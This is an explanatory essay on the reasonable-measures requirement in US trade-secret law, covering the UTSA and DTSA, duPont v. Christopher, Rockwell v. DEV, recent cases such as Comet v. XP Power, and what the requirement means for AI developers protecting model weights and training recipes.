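# The reasonable-measures requirement in trade-secret law and what it asks of AI developers

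## What is a trade secret, and what must its owner do?

A trade secret is information that gives a business an advantage because its rivals do not have it. Chemical processes, customer lists, pricing data and source code can all qualify. Trade secrets are a form of intellectual property, like patents, copyrights and trademarks, but the owner files nothing with a government office, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. If the owner takes none, the information is not a trade secret, even if it is valuable and someone obtained it dishonestly.

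In the United States, most trade-secret law began as state law. A national body of state law commissioners approved a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA), in 1979 and amended it in 1985. By 2016, 47 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, some with changes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016). That year Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which lets owners sue in federal court. The federal act leaves state law in place, so an owner can bring both kinds of claim in one lawsuit.

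### The two definitions

Federal law defines a trade secret in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3) (2021). The definition covers all kinds of business, financial, scientific and technical information, including formulas, prototypes and computer code, however it is stored. To qualify under clause (A), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Clause (B) also requires the information to have "independent economic value, actual or potential", because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

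Section 1(4) of the UTSA has the same two conditions in the opposite order, with slightly different wording on secrecy. The federal statute requires that "the owner thereof has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The UTSA, in the official text hosted by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, requires "efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances to maintain its secrecy". Read literally, the federal text puts the duty on the owner, while the UTSA leaves open whose efforts count. The UTSA also ties reasonableness to the circumstances, which the federal text does not mention. The *Texas Uniform Trade Secrets Act* combines the two, requiring the owner to have taken "reasonable measures under the circumstances".

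A lawyer could argue from these differences, but would probably lose. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that it did not intend the federal definition to be "meaningfully different" from the one courts apply in UTSA states. But it warned that states differ on what measures are enough, and that this variation can decide a case.

According to the UTSA drafters' comment, reasonable efforts include telling employees that a trade secret exists, limiting access to those who need to know, and controlling entry to the plant. Displaying the information in public, publishing it in a trade journal or advertising it can forfeit protection. The drafters added that courts do not require "extreme and unduly expensive" procedures against flagrant industrial espionage, and cited duPont v. Christopher (1970), a case about aerial photographs of an unfinished chemical plant.

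### From one factor in six to a condition

Precautions did not always have this standing. For decades American judges took their trade-secret law from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (First) of Torts* (1939), an unofficial but influential summary of court-made rules. Its § 757 made a person liable for using or disclosing another's secret after discovering it by improper means or in breach of confidence. The definition of a trade secret came in comment b to that section, which ILPI, a publisher of chemical-safety information, reprints in full. The comment's authors thought an exact definition impossible and offered six factors to consider instead:

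1. how widely people outside the business know the information;
2. how widely employees and others inside the business know it;
3. how far the owner went to guard its secrecy;
4. how valuable it is to the owner and to competitors;
5. how much effort or money the owner spent developing it;
6. how easily others could properly acquire or duplicate it.

Guarding the secret is the third factor on the list and has no special weight. A judge who worked through the factors could excuse weak precautions where the information was costly to develop and clearly unknown to the trade. This fits the comment's view of the law's purpose, since it describes the protection as "merely against breach of faith and reprehensible means of learning another's secret". If the wrong lies in what the defendant did, the owner's locks and contracts matter mainly as evidence that there was a secret.

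The UTSA turned that evidence into a requirement. Under § 1(4), information does not qualify as a trade secret without reasonable precautions, however valuable it is or however much its owner spent on research. Congress kept this structure in 2016. Rothman (2025), in *The Curious Persistence of the Six-Factor Trade Secret Test*, describes courts' continued use of the older test alongside the statutory one, so a modern opinion may treat the owner's precautions both as a requirement and as a factor to weigh.

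The UTSA also protects more kinds of information. The 1939 comment required a process or device in continuous use, which excluded ideas a firm had not yet used. The UTSA's drafters dropped that requirement and specifically meant to include negative results, because lengthy and expensive research proving that a process will not work "could be of great value to a competitor".

### Wrongful and lawful ways to learn a secret

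The owner of a trade secret has a right against misappropriation, which means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using the secret, but does not have a monopoly on the information. In both statutes, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. A company that stole nothing itself can still be liable for using information that it knew, or had reason to know, came from someone who stole it. An employee who learned the secret honestly, under a duty to keep it, can also be liable for taking it to a competitor.

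A rival may lawfully develop the same information independently, in which case both firms can hold the same trade secret at once. It may also buy the product on the open market and take it apart to learn how the maker built it, which lawyers call reverse engineering. The Senate Judiciary Committee confirmed that neither counts as improper means under the DTSA. The Texas statute permits "reverse engineering unless prohibited", which allows for a contract that forbids it.

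Information that outsiders could get easily by such routes is "readily ascertainable", and the law does not protect it even if nobody has looked for it yet. The drafters' comment in WIPO's copy of the UTSA gives trade journals and reference books as clear examples, along with products that anyone can copy once they reach the market. It cites a decision denying relief to the maker of a camera that an engineer could have reverse engineered in several days. If reverse engineering is slow and expensive, the information stays protected, and the person who works it out can claim a trade secret in the result. The relevant outsiders are those who could profit from the information, so a metal-casting method known throughout the foundry industry is not a secret, even if the general public has never heard of it.

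The owner therefore has to satisfy both clauses. Information that others in the trade could easily work out is not a trade secret, however well the firm guards it, and a careless firm can lose protection even for information that no rival could reconstruct.

### Who must prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is balanced or missing. Comet lost its jury verdict over it in the Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026). Both companies made components used in fabricating computer chips. In February 2018, three senior engineers left Comet for XP with thousands of confidential files, and in nine days they delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP's new products. While still at Comet, one of them had offered a "crew" and a "turnkey" design to a headhunter, who recorded the call and sent the recording to XP's chief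 executive. The jury awarded $20 million in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge added a permanent injunction and more than $17 million in attorney fees.

On July 14, 2026 the appeals court vacated all of it and ordered a new trial on the three secrets that the jury found XP had misappropriated. The trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. That is the rule in California, where ready ascertainability is a defence. Comet had originally sued under both California and federal law, but several days into the trial it dropped its California claims to simplify the case. XP pointed out that the burden now lay on Comet, because under the DTSA a trade secret must by definition not be readily ascertainable, but the judge left the instruction unchanged.

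By the time of the appeal, both companies agreed that the instruction was wrong, so the burden question was largely uncontested. The judges disagreed about whether the mistake mattered. XP's expert had testified that an engineer could measure many of the components by opening up products already on sale, and could find some of the concepts in public patents. Comet's lawyers responded mostly by arguing that XP's people "kept going back to the Comet documents". The majority said the issue was what XP or others could have learned by proper means, not what XP had actually done. Judge Bumatay dissented. Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* (2026) summarizes the dissent as saying that the evidence that outsiders could not readily ascertain the secrets was overwhelming and largely undisputed, and that a properly instructed jury would have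 reached the same result.

Comet has not accepted the outcome. In its *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026), Comet told the Supreme Court that the case raises the question of which side must show on appeal that an error in jury instructions was harmless. It did not contest the rule on who must prove ready ascertainability.

In a federal case, a defendant caught with the files can still win if the owner fails to show that the information was hard to obtain by proper means. Under California law, as the Ninth Circuit reads it, the defence that information was readily ascertainable works only for a defendant who actually obtained it lawfully. In *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?*, the law firm Farella Braun + Martel expects the ruling to complicate the choice between federal and California claims, because an earlier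 Ninth Circuit decision, Quintara (2025), had made bringing only federal claims look more attractive.

Comet's own secrecy measures were not at issue on appeal, but the same reasoning applies to the reasonable-measures requirement, because it is clause (A) of the definition that the owner must prove. In a civil case, the owner must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. An owner that cannot show it took reasonable measures therefore loses, without the defendant having to prove carelessness.

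### When a court tests the measures

An owner may have to defend its precautions several times in one lawsuit, against a different standard each time. The first test is usually a motion to dismiss, in which the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they amount to a legal claim. Few owners fail at this stage, because a complaint that describes passwords and confidentiality agreements is normally enough. In Trinidad v. OpenAI, recounted in IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection*, a plaintiff without a lawyer accused OpenAI of taking AI development frameworks she had created using ChatGPT. The court dismissed the claim. She had alleged no secrecy measures, and by her own account she had shared the material with OpenAI while developing it.

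An owner who needs quick relief will ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the defendant until trial. The judge must decide, often from sworn statements and a few documents, whether the owner is likely to win and whether the owner would suffer harm that money could not later repair. In extraordinary circumstances, such as when a defendant is about to flee the country, the DTSA lets a judge order the seizure of property without first hearing the other side.

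After the two sides have exchanged evidence, either may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge grants it only when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Whether an owner's measures were reasonable depends heavily on circumstances, so a defendant needs strongly one-sided evidence to win on that issue at this stage. In Rockwell v. DEV (1991), a federal appeals court overturned a summary judgment that had gone against an owner on this issue.

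At trial, the jury decides whether the owner's measures were reasonable, unless the evidence is so one-sided that the judge decides instead. An owner who wins before a properly instructed jury is in a strong position, because appeals judges defer heavily to such verdicts. Jurors in criminal cases also decide whether the measures were reasonable, because the federal crime of trade-secret theft uses the same definition of a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for criminal juries, lists the owner's reasonable measures as a separate element, which prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

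### What AI developers have to protect

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts gradually during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the work that produced it. Training data is the material the model learns from: text, code, images, worked examples, and people's judgments of which answers are better. Much of the raw material may be public, but the filtered and labelled collection that a developer assembles from it usually is not, and both statutes expressly cover compilations. The training recipe is the know-how for turning data into weights, such as the mix of data, the settings, the order of the training stages, and the lessons of failed runs. The UTSA's drafters meant trade secrets to include negative results like those lessons.

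Patents suit this material badly. A patent holder must publish the invention, and the UTSA's drafters recognised that if a court later strikes the patent down, the inventor has taught competitors the method and received nothing for it. A developer with a patented training method would also struggle to detect infringement, because it would happen inside a rival's data centre. Patents also require novelty, while much of a recipe consists of small adjustments that are valuable only in combination. Trade-secret law has never required novelty, and the 1939 comment extended protection even to an improvement "that a good mechanic can make".

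Copyright protects expression but not methods, so a rival who learned the training recipe could follow it without copying any of the developer's code. It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, because American law requires a human author and an automated process sets the weights. The copyright in individual training documents often belongs to someone else.

Secrecy avoids these difficulties, provided the developer keeps the secret. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and so give up any trade secret in them. They can still hold one in the training data and training recipe, to the extent that outsiders cannot readily work those out from the release.

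## What did duPont v. Christopher decide?

In March 1969 the chemical company duPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by an unpatented process that it had spent heavily to develop. The finished building would hide much of the process, but during construction anyone directly overhead could see parts of it. On March 19 two local photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took sixteen pictures of the site from an aircraft and delivered them to a client they refused to name.

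duPont's employees noticed the plane and had traced it to the Christophers by that afternoon, as Judge Goldberg recounted in *E.I. duPont deNemours Co. v. Christopher* (1970). The company sued the photographers. It alleged that a skilled person could work out the process from the pictures, and it asked for damages and for orders against circulating them or taking more.

### A ruling on the complaint alone

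The Christophers replied that they had committed no "actionable wrong" because they had flown in public airspace, violated no aviation standard, broken no confidence and deceived nobody. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case and ordered them to name their client, but let them appeal at once on whether duPont had stated a legal claim. In July 1970 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that duPont had stated a claim and sent the case back to the trial court. Oswald, in *The 50th Anniversary of E.I. DuPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher*, reports that the two sides then jointly asked for dismissal and that the client was still unidentified.

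Because the appeal came so early, duPont never had to prove anything about its security and had only alleged "special precautions" in its complaint. Goldberg accepted that the company had been making reasonable efforts, but described none of them. Winfrey (1970), in *Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret*, a law-journal note from that December, guessed that they consisted of fences or similar barriers around the site. The case is therefore good authority on which precautions an owner may omit, but it gives almost no guidance on which to take.

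The judges were also predicting another court's law. They had to apply Texas law, and no Texas court had faced such facts.

### Why a lawful flight could still be improper

The earlier cases favored the Christophers. Goldberg conceded that each had involved a trespass, some other illegal act or a breach of confidence, but he denied that liability was limited to those wrongs. In 1958 the Texas Supreme Court had adopted § 757 of the 1939 Restatement, which treats improper means and breach of confidence as separate grounds of liability. If only a breach of confidence could make someone liable, the clause on improper means would be redundant.

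The photographers relied on a 1960 Texas decision about an advertising scheme, in which the court said a plaintiff must show a breach of confidence. Goldberg answered that the scheme was no longer secret, because its owner had already disclosed all of it to the public and to the defendant, and that nobody had complained about how the defendant learned of it.

Goldberg still had to explain why aerial photography was improper. The Restatement treats a complete list of improper means as impossible. It describes them as means that fall below "generally accepted standards of commercial morality and reasonable conduct", with examples including wiretapping and eavesdropping. Goldberg combined this standard with Texas decisions that approved of learning a rival's process by inspecting and analysing the product. He concluded that a competitor may use a process it has reverse engineered or discovered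 through its own research, but may not avoid that work by taking the process without permission while the owner is taking reasonable precautions. The court therefore saw no need to decide whether the flight had broken any aviation rule.

Goldberg wrote that duPont also had a valid claim to stop the unnamed client from using what the pictures revealed, because all the information at that point suggested that the client had done no research of its own.

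### The price of a roof

duPont could have hidden the process by covering the site. Goldberg thought the cost would be enormous, and that the roof would stop "nothing more than a school boy's trick". The exposure was temporary, and the permanent building would end much of it anyway.

The decision rested on an argument about incentives, which Judge Richard Posner later developed in Rockwell v. DEV: a company has less reason to invent if it must pay for protection against every possible spy. Goldberg wrote that tolerance for industrial spying must end when protection costs so much that "the spirit of inventiveness is dampened". He gave no figures for the roof, the process or the likely loss, so he weighed them by impression.

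He also wrote that not everything out of plain view is protected, and that healthy competition needs "breathing room for observing a competing industrialist". Rivals may check each other's prices and examine each other's products. Owners may have to build "ordinary fences and roofs" to keep out prying eyes, but "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement". They need not guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable".

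### Is the reasoning circular?

Goldberg wrote that learning a process without doing the work to discover it is improper unless the owner discloses it or fails to take reasonable precautions. Whether the Christophers acted improperly therefore depends on whether duPont took reasonable precautions. But he also wrote that the law should not demand unreasonable precautions against someone doing "that which he ought not do in the first place", which suggests that duPont's precautions were reasonable because the Christophers acted improperly. This reasoning would be circular if the opinion contained nothing else.

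Looking at cost mostly avoids this circularity, because a builder can price a temporary roof without knowing whether aerial photography is wrongful. If the roof costs far more than it is worth, duPont's precautions were reasonable without one, and under Goldberg's rule the photographers could not lawfully take the process.

This reading is still too broad. A rival's engineer who happened to look down at the site from a scheduled passenger flight would be as guilty as the Christophers, because the roof would cost the same. That is hard to reconcile with "breathing room" for observing competitors. The difference must lie in the conduct, which Goldberg's closing formula does mention. Under that formula, nobody may take a trade secret "through deviousness" when the owner has no reasonable defence available. On this version, liability under duPont requires both a devious taking and the lack of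 an affordable defence. Neither depends on the other, so the reasoning is no longer circular.

The standard is still vague, because deviousness depends on commercial morality, which Goldberg did not define. Oswald (2020), in *The Role of "Commercial Morality" in Trade Secret Doctrine*, finds the same gap in the case law generally. Judges invoke the phrase without saying what it means, sometimes instead of analyzing the facts carefully. Oswald would keep the concept because it lets a court consider the defendant's conduct as well as the nature of the secret, but wants judges to acknowledge openly that they are using it to reach a fair result between the parties.

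Later lawmakers separated two issues that Goldberg had combined, the owner's precautions and the taker's conduct, but they did so in different ways. Under the UTSA and the DTSA, the owner's precautions are part of the definition of a trade secret, and the taker's conduct is part of the definition of misappropriation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995) defines a trade secret only as business information valuable and secret enough to give an advantage. As Rowe (2009) explains in *Contributory Negligence, Technology, and Trade Secrets*, courts following the Restatement consider precautions later, when deciding whether the defendant acquired the secret improperly. They look at how foreseeable the defendant's method was and how far the owner's failure to guard against that method made the acquisition easier.

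The difference could matter to an owner with one weak spot. Suppose a factory has no protection against drones, and an employee copies its process onto a memory stick and takes it. Under the 1995 Restatement, the lack of drone protection matters little because the thief didn't use a drone, but under the statutes the defendant can cite it as evidence that the owner's measures as a whole were inadequate and that the process was never a trade secret.

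### What happens when everyone knows the trick?

Goldberg wanted to protect companies from spying that "could not have been reasonably anticipated or prevented". This suggests that an owner's duties grow as methods of spying become familiar. A company building a plant today can hardly argue that it could not have anticipated a drone with a camera.

The facts of the case do not fit that reading well. duPont's staff detected the flight within hours, though too late to stop the pictures. It is also odd to call a schoolboy's trick unforeseeable, and Goldberg remarked that industrial espionage had become "a popular sport" in parts of industry. The photography was preventable too, since a roof would have blocked it. duPont's best argument is that it could not have prevented the photography at a reasonable cost. If that decided the case, owners need not defend against even a notorious method of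 spying as long as the defence remains too expensive.

Familiarity with a method of spying would still matter, because it removes the excuse for neglecting cheap defences. A builder who expects drones can hang tarpaulins over the most revealing equipment, or install it after the roof is on. Prices also change, so a defence that was extravagant in 1969 may be routine now. The same reasoning would apply to defences against attackers who use AI.

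Rowe wants courts to be stricter with owners. The proposal borrows from contributory negligence, a doctrine in accident law under which a victim's own carelessness counts against the claim. Owners choose how to store their secrets and how much to spend guarding them, so they are usually best placed to control the risk. Rowe argues that courts should deny recovery to owners who fail to guard against technological intrusion they should have foreseen. Judges would consider the industry, the kind of secret, how the owner stored and protected it, and the known risks of those choices. Rowe is concerned that judges still focus on physical security at the owner's premises when most secrets are now stored on computers.

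The proposal improves on a checklist of locks and passwords because it takes risks into account. Its weakness is the all-or-nothing result, since a careless owner would recover nothing even from a deliberate thief. That is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's view that the law should not make owners pay to prevent what others ought not to do.

At least one federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, has been much more forgiving. Its 2024 decision in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* concerned a company that sold life-insurance quotation software built on an encrypted database of rates. A competitor obtained access by sending an email that falsely implied he worked with a licensed customer, and Compulife did not check. Email impersonation is among the most foreseeable attacks, and a second identity check costs little. The court said that Compulife perhaps should have had one, but held that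 the lapse did not cancel out its encryption, licensing and other security. It also repeated from its 2020 ruling in the same dispute that a method of reconnaissance may be improper even if the owner took no measures against it.

### How far later courts have taken it

Winfrey welcomed the decision and read it broadly, as leaving only reverse engineering, independent research and voluntary disclosure by the owner as proper ways to learn a secret. The drafters' comment to the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1985) also lists published literature, a licence from the owner, and observation of an item in public use or on public display. The same comment endorses the result in duPont, giving an overflight to learn a competitor's plant layout during construction as an example of "otherwise lawful conduct which is improper under the circumstances".

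The case has had less influence on courts than its fame suggests. By Oswald's count, about sixty published court opinions cited it in its first fifty years, while law-review commentators cited it more than 250 times. Only thirteen court opinions cited its remarks on commercial morality. Oswald also found no other published decision that held a defendant liable for taking a trade secret when the defendant had not broken any law, contract or confidence.

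Compulife came close to involving conduct as innocent on its face as the Christophers'. The defendants, who competed with Compulife, had used software to collect millions of quotes from its public website, and the Eleventh Circuit compared this to surreptitious aerial photography. The court treats duPont as binding precedent and quoted its broad rule that taking a secret without permission, while the owner is taking reasonable precautions, is misappropriation. But the judges also relied on the defendants' deception and on their copying the order of Compulife's code, and they said that automated collection of web data may be perfectly legitimate.

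Diaz, Reus & Targ's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), filed in the Supreme Court for one of the competitors, raised the most serious legal objection to duPont so far. Goldberg was interpreting a 1939 Restatement that set no firm boundary on improper means, but Congress set one in the DTSA, whose list of exclusions ends with "any other lawful means of acquisition". The firm's argument implies that federal law would now permit the Christophers' flight if it was lawful.

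The argument is strong against the broad rule, because a judge who condemns lawful conduct on grounds of commercial morality seems to ignore the exclusion. It is weaker against the result in duPont. The DTSA also lists "espionage through electronic or other means" as improper, and secretly photographing a rival's unfinished plant for an anonymous client fits the ordinary meaning of espionage. A court could reach Goldberg's outcome on that ground without relying on commercial morality.

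The Supreme Court denied the petition on February 24, 2025. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) noted that in nearly ten years the Court had not taken any case on the meaning of the DTSA. Denying a petition does not endorse the decision below, so the conflict between duPont's broad rule and the federal text remains unresolved.

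## How did Rockwell v. DEV weigh the cost of secrecy?

Goldberg excused duPont from roofing its plant without estimating what the roof would cost or what the secret was worth. Two decades later, in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated* (1991), Judge Richard Posner considered a more ordinary dispute over drawings that a manufacturer's engineers and suppliers used every day. Posner had been a leading scholar of the economics of law before joining the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. In his opinion for the case, he explained what an owner's precautions are for and how to judge whether they are sufficient.

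### Drawings in a vault, and copies outside it

Rockwell Graphic Systems made printing presses for newspapers and sold replacement parts. It often paid independent machine shops, which it called vendors, to make a part. The vendor needed a "piece part drawing", which gave the dimensions, tolerances, materials and methods of manufacture. Rockwell believed that nobody could work out all of this from the part itself, so it had not tried to patent the parts and relied on keeping the drawings secret.

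Rockwell kept the original drawings in a vault, in a building that only authorized employees with identification could enter. Most of these employees were engineers, of whom Rockwell had 200. They signed confidentiality agreements, signed each drawing out of the vault and returned it after use. Vendors also signed confidentiality agreements, and Rockwell stamped each drawing with a notice that it contained proprietary material.

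The vault gave limited protection because both engineers and vendors could make working copies. Engineers were supposed to destroy theirs when they finished. Vendors had agreed to return drawings after filling an order, but Rockwell did not enforce this, because a vendor would need the drawing again for a repeat order. Even shops that had bid and lost could keep the drawings, since they might make the lowest bid next time. Posner wrote that tens of thousands of copies were "floating around" outside the vault, many of them outside the company.

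Robert Fleck, who had access to the drawings, left Rockwell in 1975 and three years later became president of DEV, a competing manufacturer. Pasquale Peloso, another Rockwell employee, joined DEV the following year, after Rockwell fired him because a security guard had caught him taking piece part drawings out of the plant. Rockwell sued in 1984, and during discovery it found 600 piece part drawings at DEV, 100 of which were Rockwell's. DEV said it had obtained them lawfully from Rockwell's customers or vendors, but it could not show which customers or vendors had supplied them.

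### Two readings of the same evidence

A magistrate, Joan Lefkow, recommended summary judgment for DEV because Rockwell had not really kept the drawings secret. In January 1990, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois adopted the recommendation in *Rockwell Graphic System v. Dev Industries*. The judge said Rockwell had shown that it had a security system, but DEV had shown that many piece part drawings like those in dispute escaped it. The judge cited essentially uncontradicted evidence that a newspaper, the Southtown Economist, held many piece part drawings and had shared them with many others. Two other firms also had such drawings, and one had scores.

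The Seventh Circuit reversed on February 11, 1991. Posner wrote that customers held assembly drawings, which show how the parts of a press fit together, much like furniture assembly instructions. Rockwell claimed no trade secret in those. It admitted giving customers a few piece part drawings, but these showed obsolete parts and a safety device and were not among the drawings it accused DEV of taking. Posner did not mention the Southtown Economist.

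This disagreement about the facts matters because Posner accepted that if Rockwell had given customers the disputed drawings without asking for confidentiality, DEV could have obtained them from those customers without doing anything wrong, and Rockwell would have had no claim. The reversal therefore offers little help to an owner whose customers actually hold the secret and are free to pass it on.

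DEV also objected that Rockwell had put the same confidentiality notice on its assembly drawings as on its piece part drawings. It suggested that a firm that claims too much should lose protection for its genuine secrets. Posner rejected this because it would leave owners on a "razor's edge", where they would be accused of overclaiming if they stamped everything and of sloppiness if they stamped selectively.

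### Why the law protects secrets at all

Posner discussed what precautions are for before asking whether Rockwell had taken enough. Their purpose depends on why the law protects trade secrets, and he described two views of why it does.

The more common conception starts with an independent wrong, such as theft or breach of contract. Trade-secret law then lets the victim recover damages based on the competitive value of the information. The aim is to deter schemes that only move wealth from one firm to another.

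The alternative view, which Posner illustrated with duPont, treats trade secrets as socially valuable information that deserves protection even against otherwise lawful conduct. Its aim is to encourage invention.

Posner doubted that the two conceptions were far apart and preferred to call them different emphases. Even duPont required improper means for liability and allowed reverse engineering. He suggested that reverse engineering is allowed because it uses technical skills that society wants to encourage, and because people should be free to take apart what they have bought. Illinois law had elements of both conceptions, so he considered Rockwell's precautions under each.

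### What precautions prove

When liability depends on an independent wrong, precautions help show how the defendant got the information. Rockwell could not prove directly that Fleck and Peloso had stolen the 100 drawings. But the harder it was to obtain such drawings lawfully, the more likely DEV had obtained them unlawfully.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference this can make. Take some invented numbers. A juror starts out thinking it equally likely that DEV tried to steal drawings and that it looked for them only by lawful routes. An attempted theft would have had a 10% chance of putting Rockwell's drawings in DEV's files. If Rockwell was careless, a lawful search would have had a 20% chance. Once the drawings turn up at DEV, the probability of theft is:

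(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 1/3

Now suppose that Rockwell was careful, so that a lawful search would have had only a 2% chance of success:

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 5/6

Rockwell had to show that wrongdoing was more likely than not. Finding its drawings in DEV's files would therefore prove theft if Rockwell had guarded them carefully, but not if it had been careless.

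By the same calculation, a precaution helps the owner show theft only if it reduces the chance of lawful discovery proportionally more than the chance of theft. A better lock that made both ten times harder would reduce the two chances to 2% and 1%, and the probability of theft would still be one third. Confidentiality agreements close lawful routes cheaply because they turn most leaks into breaches. A vendor who passed a drawing to DEV would have broken its agreement with Rockwell, so the thousands of copies held by vendors opened fewer lawful routes than one might expect. Posner likewise held that sharing drawings with a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose did not forfeit protection, because those outsiders took on a duty of confidence.

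If the aim of trade-secret law is to encourage invention, precautions are mainly evidence that the secret has real value. Posner asked why the law, "whose machinery is far from costless," should bother to provide a remedy if Rockwell had spent very little on keeping the drawings from competitors. In that case, he wrote, the information could not have been worth much.

This inference is less reliable than the one about theft. A firm may spend little on security because its secret is easy to keep, or spend a lot to hide something that has nothing to do with invention. Fishman and Varadarajan (2024), in *Earning Trade Secrets*, describe companies that claimed trade secrets in workplace-injury statistics, employee-diversity data and consumer complaints. In another of their examples, the Supreme Court of Washington accepted that the zip codes where Lyft's drivers picked up and dropped off passengers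 were a trade secret, although Lyft had not shown that it spent anything to generate them. Fishman and Varadarajan would protect only information that the claimant made a meaningful economic investment in creating. If the aim is to reward invention, that is a more direct test than how much the owner spent on secrecy.

Posner also thought that precautions prevent windfalls. If an owner has let a secret fall into the public domain, the defendant could have taken it from there freely, so the owner should not collect damages merely because the defendant took it from them instead. He compared such a defendant to someone who steals property without realizing that its owner has abandoned it. He also drew an analogy with trademarks. An owner who ignores infringements shows that they do not value the mark much, and may leave an infringer unaware that anyone owns it.

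The windfall argument justifies requiring that the information still be secret, but not the statutes' further requirement that the owner have worked to keep it secret, because a careless owner whose secret has luckily never leaked has given nothing to the public.

### How much security is enough?

Spending more on security strengthens the owner's evidence, but it also raises the owner's costs, some of them indirectly. Posner therefore concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". If Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers would have had to share one drawing by passing it around or working on it in the same room. Vendors could hardly have made parts without copies, so Rockwell might have had to bring that work in house.

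Rockwell could obviously have done more to protect its secrets, but Posner asked whether the additional security would have been worth more than it cost. This implies that an owner must take a further measure only if the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its direct and indirect cost.

Rockwell's approach resembles the test in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), the best-known American case on the meaning of negligence. A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. As in a trade-secret case, he was judging the care taken by the party that had suffered the loss and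 wanted compensation. If a precaution would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, P has to be the reduction in probability.

Posner did not cite Carroll Towing or give a formula in his Rockwell opinion. He warned that nobody could answer the question as precisely as he had posed it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. A company has a secret worth $100 million, with a 10% chance of leaking in any given year, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. It considers two measures separately:

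| Measure | Leak risk with the measure | Expected loss prevented per year | Cost per year | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on copying | 6% | $4 million | $5 million | No |
| Sign-out log | 9% | $1 million | $0.2 million | Yes |

The copying ban would prevent four times as much loss as the log, but it costs more than it saves, so the company may reasonably do without it. The log hardly reduces the risk, but it is so cheap that the company would struggle to justify leaving it out.

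Suppose that $4.5 million of the ban's cost is lost working time and only $0.5 million is spent on guards and equipment. A court that counted only the direct cost would see a $4 million benefit for $0.5 million and would fault the company for refusing the ban. Posner insisted on counting indirect costs too, which brings the total to $5 million, so under his approach the court would not fault the company. Indirect costs would matter in the same way for a ban on copying an AI model's weights, if researchers needed copies to do their work.

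Rockwell's failure to ban copying, which Posner used as his example, was the easiest of its omissions to defend. Letting losing bidders keep their drawings is harder to justify, because the bidders had no immediate use for them and Rockwell could have sent fresh copies before the next round of bidding. But Rockwell considered a shop's ethical standards before using it as a vendor, and as far as the record showed, no shop had ever abused its trust. Recalling the drawings would have cost little, but it might also have prevented very little misuse.

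Courts may instead judge an owner's security measures as a whole. In Compulife, the Eleventh Circuit excused the lack of an identity check that would have cost little, because the company's other measures were adequate. In practice, omitting a cheap and useful measure counts against the owner but does not necessarily defeat the claim.

### Why a jury should usually decide

Posner wrote that a judge can decide on summary judgment what precautions are reasonable "only in an extreme case", because the costs and benefits vary from case to case and people who know the industry have to estimate them. In the example above, if the copying ban cut the risk to 4% instead of 6%, it would prevent $6 million of expected loss and be worth its $5 million cost. Two honest experts could easily disagree by two percentage points, and a judge may not choose between them on summary judgment.

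The court held only that a reasonable jury could find Rockwell's measures reasonable. The jury could then infer misappropriation from those measures together with DEV's failure to identify a lawful source for the drawings. Posner also criticized the district court for deciding an important commercial case in an opinion of one and a half printed pages.

Leaving the balance to juries protects owners from losing early, but it makes results hard to predict. In *Indecision*, Meade criticizes courts for applying the requirement inconsistently, even within a single jurisdiction. This inconsistency is unsurprising because courts are weighing costs and benefits that nobody has measured.

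It also makes lawsuits longer. In a later opinion in the same dispute, Posner wrote that the plaintiff's side won a permanent injunction after ten years of litigation. DEV went out of business, and the plaintiff alleged that it promptly reappeared as Tensor Group. The plaintiff went back to court to have Tensor held in contempt of the injunction.

### Does the requirement waste money on fences?

Several scholars have asked why the owner of a trade secret must take reasonable measures to protect the secret before being able to sue, when a landowner can sue a trespasser without having built a fence.

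*The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (Lemley, 2008) argues that trade-secret law substitutes for physical security. duPont did not need a roof over its plant because the law protected the plant. Without that protection, companies would spend too much on physical security and share too little information with partners and new employees.

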